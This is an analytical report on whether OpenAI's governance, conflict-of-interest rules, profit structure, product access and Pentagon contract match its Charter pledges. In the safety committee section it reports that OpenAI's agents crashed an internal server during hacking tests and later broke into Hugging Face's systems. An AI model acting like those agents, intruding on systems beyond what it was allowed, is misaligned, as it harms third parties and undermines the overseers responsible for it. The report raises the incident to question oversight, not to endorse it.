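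The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board also has a right to approve the company's actions on these subjects. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

OpenAI's broader defense is that raising capital serves the mission. In its May 2025 letter, it said that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. It added that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion. If OpenAI could not keep up, it argued, a few companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The Charter gives this argument some support, since OpenAI wrote there that it would need substantial resources and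 must be at the cutting edge.

This is a good argument for having investors, but a weaker one for letting directors weigh investors' interests against the mission. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, while the mission-first terms were in force. OpenAI told the attorney general that many later investors had declined to invest because its structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". It could have addressed that complaint by issuing ordinary shares while keeping the mission first in the new company's certificate, as Not For Private Gain proposed.

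Some investors might have refused those terms as well. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. OpenAI may have been unable to raise what it wanted on the old terms, but it has not shown this publicly.

Critics complain that a duty that once covered the whole business now covers only one part of it. Not For Private Gain considered the final terms a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and called the rule on safety and security the most important concession. But it regretted that the rule did not extend to other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

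The critics have the stronger case, because in the Charter OpenAI placed its fiduciary duty under "Broadly distributed benefits", beside its promises about serving everyone and not concentrating power, and dealt with safety under a separate heading. The company's directors may now weigh humanity's interests against those of shareholders when deciding who gains from AGI and who controls it, unless the decision also counts as one about safety or security. The attorneys general chose that exception sensibly, since safety may well be the subject on which a bad decision would do the most lasting harm.

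Outsiders can't tell how many decisions paragraph 8 covers. It applies to everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do and decide in that role, but the full scope of the committee's authority is set out in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum quotes one passage from it, about reviewing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain said OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". It asked, for instance, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

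Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified at the 2026 trial that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes does not include reasons for the delays, so it is hard to judge how much the company gave up.

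On July 4, 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed one of the company's internal servers during tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Restarting such tests seems, on any ordinary reading, to be a safety and security decision, which would have obliged the PBC's directors to consider only the mission if it reached them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, or whether the SSC had heard about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the committee's role in those decisions and to publish the 2024 resolution and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

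## Has OpenAI minimized conflicts of interest, as it pledged?

In the Charter, OpenAI claims a duty to humanity and promises to act diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit". It has had conflict-of-interest rules since 2019, and Altman says he has stayed out of some decisions in which he had money at stake. But OpenAI's founders and staff now stand to gain far more than they did in 2018, and the company has kept several conflicts it could easily have avoided.

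### What the pledge covers

People have a conflict of interest when they must decide something for others' benefit and also stand to gain from the outcome. The conflict exists whether or not it changes their decision. OpenAI pledged only to minimize conflicts, and it could hardly have eliminated them once it began paying staff partly in equity. The pledge also covers only conflicts that could compromise broad benefit. A fair test is whether OpenAI let a serious conflict continue when it had a practical way to end it.

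OpenAI introduced its first detailed safeguards with the capped-profit company in March 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the new partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. Altman told Congress in May 2023, in testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter, that most directors were independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

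These limits applied only to stakes in OpenAI itself. They did not cover a director who owned shares in one of OpenAI's suppliers, or who had an interest in another director's investments. Testimony and exhibits at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed conflicts of both kinds.

The 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General contains neither of the 2019 rules. Instead, it requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent and lets the PBC's board decide which of them are. OpenAI may have kept the old voting rule in its internal policies, but outsiders can't check. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that OpenAI never published the details of the stricter conflict rules it adopted after November 2023.

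### Brockman's notes and his stake

Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while the founders argued over OpenAI's structure. In September 2017 he wrote in private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge in Musk's case quoted the notes in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He also wrote that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the other founders' ability to choose. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they would stay with the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, and that if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

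Brockman also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. The judge was deciding only whether Musk's claims should go to trial, and at that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favor, so her order is not a finding that Brockman acted out of greed. But the notes do show that one of the people weighing whether OpenAI needed a for-profit arm hoped to get rich from it. OpenAI published its pledge to minimize conflicts of interest less than a year later.

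Brockman testified on May 4, 2026, that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, as Newsday (2026) reported. That is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not donated most of the stake to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

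Brockman's stake is a serious conflict of interest under the Charter's pledge, even though founders of successful startups often own stakes this large and he could fairly say that he earned his by building the company. A decision that raised OpenAI's value by a tenth would be worth about $3 billion to Brockman, its president, whether or not it was good for anyone else.

Brockman's testimony also revealed closer financial ties to Altman than the public had known about, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). In 2017 Altman gave him a $10 million stake in the family office that manages Altman's investments, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Brockman also owns shares in two startups Altman has backed. Musk's lawyers argued that these interests gave Brockman a reason to side with Altman.

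That argument matters most for the years before November 2023, when Brockman sat on the board that was supposed to supervise Altman. The 2019 limits applied to stakes in OpenAI's partnership, so they would not have covered a stake in the family office.

### Altman's outside investments

Altman doesn't have Brockman's conflict of interest, because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI and a higher share price doesn't directly make him richer. His salary in 2024 was $66,000. When the press reported that September that he might receive a large stake in the restructured company, he told employees there were no such plans, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

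But his fortune is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. On May 12, 2026, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine such companies, together worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian version of a Reuters report, lists the largest as $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging therapies. By the end of 2025, Altman had sold his shares in Reddit, which were worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024.

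Altman's defense is recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a personal interest. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to look into working with Helion, but that he took no part on either side of the companies' 2024 energy agreement and did not sign it. His answer about OpenAI's May 2024 content deal with Reddit was weaker. When Molo said that Altman had an obvious conflict in leading those talks, Altman replied that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve all the final terms.

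The size of the stake matters too. Molo also asked about a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman held shares worth only $3.2 million. Such a small part of his fortune seems unlikely to have decided such a large contract. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, puts the contract at $20 billion and points out that Brockman and D'Angelo also own Cerebras shares. OpenAI describes D'Angelo as an independent director.

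Helion is the hardest case for OpenAI to defend. According to Business Today, Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion, which was running low on cash and behind on its technical promises. The round would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, and greatly increased the value of his stake. He also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was completing its investment in OpenAI. Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decision, but some employees were uneasy that he had pushed for the investment, and those who reviewed it doubted that it was viable.

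Recusal works poorly in a case like this. It keeps an executive's vote out of a decision, but Altman had already proposed the idea, and the staff who had to assess it worked for him. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, which carries the Journal's report, adds that he sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares through his family office. Neither company was part of OpenAI's core business, and OpenAI had recently told employees to cut back on side projects. It would have lost little by refusing to invest in any company that its chief executive partly owned.

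Public companies usually handle the problem by barring top executives from holding large outside stakes and paying them in shares. At OpenAI, that would give the chief executive less reason to favor Helion but more reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of broad benefit. The Charter's pledge fits better with Altman owning no OpenAI stock, and either selling his shares in companies that deal with OpenAI or having OpenAI not deal with them.

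OpenAI may soon have to disclose more about its conflicts of interest. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for information about OpenAI's conflict policies. That month, ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to examine OpenAI's filings before the company sold shares to the public. By the end of June OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman has invested.

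### Employees' equity and the exit agreements

When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, according to the January 2026 order. It wanted to offer "startup-like equity" because it was competing for researchers with companies that already did.

The cap on returns was meant to limit how much anyone could gain by putting profit first, but it was very high. A company witness testified that the total was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive a share of the remaining returns only after that. Employees now own ordinary, uncapped stock whose value rises with the company's. OpenAI has also let staff sell shares to outside investors, which allowed staff to profit from a high valuation without waiting for an IPO.

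The recapitalization set employees' interests against the Foundation's, because any stock that went to the Foundation would reduce everyone else's percentage. The Foundation received 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's directors and that the board approved the terms unanimously. Independent advice is a sensible precaution, and a stronger one than relying on the goodwill of people who would gain if the charity received less.

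Equity also gave OpenAI a way to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologized, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

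Making former employees' equity depend on their silence was a clearer breach of the pledge than paying staff in stock, because OpenAI needed to offer equity to recruit people but did not need to attach this condition. Former employees are among the few people who can tell the public about safety problems inside an AI company, and these agreements gave them a large financial reason not to. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but only after the press had exposed it.

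### Two boards with nearly the same directors

After the recapitalization, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and so had to reconcile the two boards' different legal duties. These can be hard to reconcile under paragraph 13 of the California memorandum, which requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but most of its members would also be directors of the company that must provide the resources. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

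OpenAI's recent appointments added another kind of conflict. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Customers, unlike investors, want low prices, but both may want a new model released quickly, so a director who runs a customer company could find it harder to support a delay.

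The attorneys general negotiated several remedies. Under paragraph 16, OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and the PBC must have separate committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each with only independent directors. An independent pay committee would keep Altman from helping to set his own compensation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them.

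Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so that they understand their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training may help directors notice conflicts of interest, but it can't remove them, and the compliance officer works for the company that the directors are being taught to oversee.

Paragraph 14 goes further by giving OpenAI a year from the recapitalization to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a matching condition. OpenAI met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. Because he was a new director, no one had to leave the PBC's board, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both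 boards.

OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they couldn't rely on what he told them, and a board that also runs the company should know more about it. Two separate boards might also spend months disputing decisions that OpenAI needed to make quickly.

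*OpenAI Report Card* replies that two directors out of eleven meet the minimum in the agreement but leave the board "overwhelmingly conflicted". It also suggests that OpenAI chose Christiano partly for publicity, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. Whatever the motive, his appointment was useful because he can question the other directors and record his dissent without having a duty to shareholders. But he and Kolter need at least four directors with divided duties to join them to win a vote of the full board.

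The critics have the better argument, because OpenAI's arrangements show that directors can be well informed without serving on both boards. Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information that its directors regularly share. OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same access and take away their votes on the PBC's board. If four more directors made that change, most of the Foundation's board would have a duty only to the mission.

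## Does wide access to OpenAI's products count as broadly distributed benefit?

OpenAI can spread the benefits of AI by sharing the money it makes or by letting people use what it builds. OpenAI commits in the Charter's "Broadly distributed benefits" section to use its influence over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", without specifying which method it will use. From 2019 it capped investors' returns so that a nonprofit would receive the profits if they became enormous. Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has owned ordinary stock instead, and OpenAI's leaders now talk much more about giving everyone access to AI.

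### How the profit caps worked

Under a 20-fold cap, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $20 million. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists the limits on Microsoft's three largest investments.

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
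| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

Later investors accepted lower multiples, presumably because OpenAI had become a safer investment. Microsoft could still have collected $92 billion on its $13 billion investment before reaching its limits. OpenAI's witness testified that the total cap for everyone was "north of $250 billion."

The yearly increase made the 2023 cap much weaker than it looked. By January 2032, if the increases compounded and Microsoft had received no payouts, the cap on that one investment would have reached about $258 billion, more than the $250 billion the witness gave as a minimum for all investors and employees together. The longer OpenAI took to pay its investors, the more it would have owed them before the nonprofit received anything.

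### The caps compared with the Foundation's stake

OpenAI says that under its current structure, all stockholders, including the Foundation with its 26% stake, share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

If the total cap stays fixed at $250 billion, the nonprofit does better with its 26% stake than under the caps unless OpenAI eventually pays out more than about $338 billion. If P is the total payout in billions of dollars, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps until P passes 250, and then gets P − 250. With the stake, it gets 0.26 × P from the start. The two are equal when 0.74 × P = 250, which gives a P of about 338.

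| Total paid out | Nonprofit's money under a fixed $250 billion cap | Nonprofit's money from a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the caps are much better if it becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. Even a small chance of the second outcome can make the caps better on average. Suppose OpenAI will pay out either $200 billion or $5 trillion. The nonprofit would then do better on average under the caps if the chance of the larger payout were more than about 1.5%.

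The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favor the stake:

- Timing. Under the caps the nonprofit might have waited decades for its money, while the Foundation can start spending now. Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, said the new structure gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".
- Growth of the cap. The total would have risen with the yearly increases on Microsoft's 2023 investment and with each new investor. But if OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the total cap would have had to exceed $740 billion before the stake became the better deal.
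- Dilution. When a company issues new stock, everyone else's percentage falls. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new stock, the Foundation's share fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed a current figure.
- The effect of the caps on fundraising. Investors might not have given OpenAI enough money to reach such profits if their returns had stayed capped.

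The Foundation's share may soon shrink again. OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. If it raised $30 billion by selling new stock, the Foundation's share would fall only to a little under 22%, and its stake would be worth roughly $300 billion on paper.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which OpenAI says will bring it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would restore some of what the nonprofit lost in the most profitable outcomes, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, because the company has not published the number of shares. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise would value it at around $5 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out that much, the nonprofit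 would have received 95% of the money under a fixed cap. The warrant would have to be very large to make up the difference.

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain warned that a deadline for a tenfold rise would also give the Foundation a reason to hurry, even where the public's interests called for caution. It worried that this might influence the Safety and Security Committee's decisions on whether OpenAI may release a model.

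Not For Private Gain called it unlikely that the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. That seems right, although nobody can be sure without the full terms of the caps. Investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion evidently expected it to pay out far more than $338 billion over time. If OpenAI built systems that could do most paid work better than people, it could pay out trillions, and the caps would have sent most of that to the nonprofit unless the caps had risen as fast as the payouts.

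### What the Foundation has done with its money

The OpenAI Foundation already has $167 billion in assets, including its stake in OpenAI, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026). This figure is hard to compare with the $190 billion estimate because the two may value the stake at different dates.

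When it recapitalized, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It had already promised $50 million to nonprofits and community organizations. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and listed jobs and support for communities among its areas of work.

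Not For Private Gain praised these areas and some of the people hired to run them, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the work on resilience. But it criticized the pace. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth. US law would require a private foundation with that much wealth to spend about 5% a year, or nearly $10 billion. The Foundation made its first full-time hires almost five months after the recapitalization, and by September 2026 it still had no chief executive.

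A new foundation can waste a lot of money by spending before it has staff to choose the grants, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in stock that it can't sell on a public exchange. Those are good reasons for a slow first year. They would be less convincing for a slow second or third, especially as Altman told Time in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation has little time to prepare people for it.

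The public also gains less if the Foundation pays for things the company would have bought anyway. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, and Not For Private Gain noted that they appeared to be contributing from their businesses. Not For Private Gain raised a similar worry about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from new stock or from existing holdings such as the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the shares, OpenAI's investors would give up nothing, and assets meant for humanity would go to one government.

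### From a free chatbot to a "personal AGI"

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", and more than a million people registered within five days. The company gradually came to describe such access as a way of carrying out its mission. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* said that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right". In the April 2026 principles, Altman made it OpenAI's goal to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

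Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the fullest version in June in *Built for broad benefit*, which compares AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People first used electricity for practical things such as light, pumps and refrigeration, and later found uses that nobody had planned. On this view, OpenAI should make AI cheap and plentiful, and people will work out what to do with it. The plan's three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while working to share the gains widely, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

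Altman and Pachocki say everyone should have the opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but they don't explain how anyone would receive it, and they don't mention the OpenAI Foundation or its stock. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that OpenAI published the plan alongside the announcement of its IPO filing. Investors could see a very large market for OpenAI's products in what other readers saw as a promise to humanity.

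The comparison with electricity supports their case less than they suggest. They acknowledge that electricity's benefits reached people unevenly. Private power companies had little interest in wiring remote farms, and much of the rural United States got electricity only after the mid-1930s, often through cooperatives that borrowed from the federal government. The cooperatives' customers got cheap power, but they also owned the utility and elected its board, while using OpenAI's products gives people no ownership or vote.

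### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave the team data that outsiders don't have. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The team checked its method against human judgments of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

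"How People Use ChatGPT" reported 700 million weekly users by July 2025, or around 10% of the world's adults. The number of people was somewhat lower, because one person can have two accounts. By September 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people. No charity could easily reach so many people so quickly, but most people still don't use ChatGPT in a given week.

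People mostly use ChatGPT for everyday tasks. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were for practical guidance, about 24% were for writing, and about 24% were for looking up information. About one in ten were requests for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% were about computer programming. The share of messages about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, although their number more than tripled.

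The users have also become more varied. In the months after the launch, about 80% of active users with identifiable names had typically masculine ones, and by June 2025 that share had fallen to 48%. Young adults still account for much of the use, with those under 26 sending 46% of the messages from adults who gave their age. Between May 2024 and May 2025, use grew disproportionately in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 per person.

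OpenAI went further in its summary, saying that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But fast growth from a very low base can still mean few users. Chatterji and colleagues also measured each country's adoption as a share of its internet users, so their comparison leaves out people who are not online. These are often the poorest people, and they get no direct benefit from a free chatbot.

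The study is strong evidence that OpenAI has distributed its product widely, but weaker evidence that the product benefits the people who use it. The study looked for signs of satisfaction in users' next messages, and by July 2025 good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. But a student may be pleased with a wrong answer, or with an essay that taught them nothing. The sample also excluded users under 18, the group many parents and teachers would most like to know about.

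### Paid plans, advertising and restricted models

People with access to ChatGPT don't all get the same service. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* lists four plans for individuals (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), and all but Free cost money. Businesses and schools have their own plans. Altman wants to give everyone AI "with a lot of compute power", but OpenAI has to ration computing power, and people who pay get more of it.

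Paying customers also make the free plan possible. Brockman said in autumn 2026 that OpenAI now earned most of its revenue from corporate customers, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report. A student using ChatGPT for free may be getting help that a bank has indirectly paid for, and that does spread the benefit. But the student can rely on this only while OpenAI finds it worthwhile, and OpenAI has never promised any particular level of quality for the free plan.

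In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in the United States, which gave it another way to pay for free use. Advertising can keep ChatGPT available to people who cannot afford a subscription. It also gives OpenAI a reason to keep them talking longer than is useful and to care about what advertisers want.

OpenAI also limits access for safety reasons. It designated its model GPT-6 Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, meaning that it could be very dangerous in a hacker's hands. In September 2026 it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations and said that users on its paid plans would get access next. It reserved the full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. That last restriction is easy to reconcile with the Charter, because people who can't use a dangerous tool still benefit if criminals can't use it either. Keeping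 a safe and useful model from people who can't pay is harder to defend as being for "the benefit of all", even if OpenAI needs the income.

### Whether access is enough

The argument for counting access as benefit starts with the Charter's wording. OpenAI promised that AGI would be *used* for everyone's benefit and did not promise anyone a share of its profits. A free tutor or a clear explanation of a medical bill can help somebody immediately, without a foundation choosing them for a grant. The value may be very large. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of at least $97 billion in 2024. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they actually pay. The estimate includes other companies' products and rests on experiments about hypothetical or limited choices, but it is nearly a hundred times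 what the Foundation planned to spend in its first full year of grants.

Critics object that a user is only a customer. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for years has no claim on OpenAI's profits and no vote on its prices, its limits or what it builds AI for. They can switch to a competitor, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat them well as long as good competitors exist. But switching doesn't give them any of the money OpenAI has already made or any influence over how it will use AGI.

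If wide access were enough, almost any company with a popular product could say it had fulfilled the Charter. OpenAI has sometimes described its mission in ways that make wide access sound sufficient. At an event about the usage study in September 2025, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone", and that it built AI to help people solve hard problems. That November, Not For Private Gain objected to nearly identical wording in OpenAI's March policy submission, because it could be read to mean that OpenAI advances its mission mainly by making useful tools, which would not distinguish it from an ordinary AI company.

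The critics' point is much stronger for AGI as the Charter defines it. Today a translator can use ChatGPT to work faster and earn more. If a future system translates better than she does and her clients can use it directly, she will still have access to it but will lose her income. Her clients will keep part of what they used to pay her, and the rest will go to the system's owners. Cheap AI might lower the price of many things she buys, but she would still need income to pay for the rest, so a share of the profits could matter more to her than access to a better chatbot.

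Altman recognizes the problem when he writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. Taxes and public spending could spread the money more widely than any one company's foundation. But OpenAI can't count on governments to do this, and if they did, OpenAI would not be the one distributing the benefit. An IPO would let the public buy a share of the profits, but only people with savings to invest could do so, and according to Mint, Altman has ruled one out until OpenAI can make confident claims about the safety of its models.

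Wide access is a real benefit, and probably the largest that OpenAI has given the public so far. But it doesn't replace a share in the profits from AGI. The profit caps were supposed to secure that share, and the recapitalization reduced it in the cases where it would be worth most. Altman and Pachocki write that a good future can't be one in which a small number of institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". At the recapitalization, Microsoft, other investors, and current and former employees held 74% of OpenAI's stock.

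## Has OpenAI avoided uses that harm humanity or concentrate power?

In the Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The promise covers AI as well as AGI, so it applies to the products OpenAI already sells. OpenAI could break it by enabling its customers to use those products in these ways.

OpenAI doesn't define "harm humanity" or "unduly". Almost any powerful tool harms somebody, and OpenAI doesn't say when harm to some people counts as harm to humanity. "Unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, which is reasonable because most people want an elected government to have more power than a private militia. But it leaves OpenAI to judge each case.

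The practical rules are in OpenAI's usage policies, which list what customers may not do with its products. Military work is the hardest case for these rules, because people can disagree about whether a contract protects humanity or helps to kill people.

### From a ban on military use to case-by-case approval

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It then removed the general ban on military use, though customers still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change that week.

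A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that some national security work fit its mission, such as a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI still describes the 2024 revision only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service. This description is inadequate because the revision also opened the way to working with armies.

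Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the new rules emphasized legality over safety, and that much of what militaries do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said it would be disingenuous to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming to have no part in the use of weapons.

An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval". OpenAI added law enforcement to that rule in the version that took effect on November 20, 2026. Customers still may not use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, but OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its prohibitions.

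The Charter does not ban military work, so OpenAI did not break it by lifting its own ban. But OpenAI replaced a rule that outsiders could understand with decisions it makes in private.

### The Pentagon agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to contract documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

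Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to use the companies' models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign a contract without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the decision in August.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cited a New York Times report that Altman had contacted the Pentagon's technology chief one day after Anthropic received its ultimatum. Within 24 hours, OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework, and OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful use" wording that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

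*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, explained why those words mattered so much. Both sides believed that a company under such a contract could not legally build its safeguards to refuse a lawful and otherwise safe request, so any further limit had to be in the contract itself. Thezvi did not vouch for this legal theory, but it explains why Anthropic would not rely on its technical safeguards alone.

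OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal, uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, OpenAI announced three "red lines" and quoted part of the contract. In July it published principles for all its national security work. The three sets of limits differ:

| Subject | Red line | Contract wording OpenAI has published | July principles |
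|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans (added March 2) | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No use of force without "appropriate" human judgment |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No automated decisions | None where the same authorities require a human to approve | None without appropriate human judgment and accountability |

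OpenAI's red line on weapons is absolute, but the published contract wording bars little that the Pentagon had not already barred. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires only that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI (2026) nevertheless told Amnesty International in writing that all three red lines were in the agreement. Either the absolute ban is in an unpublished part of the contract, or OpenAI has described a conditional ban as an absolute one.

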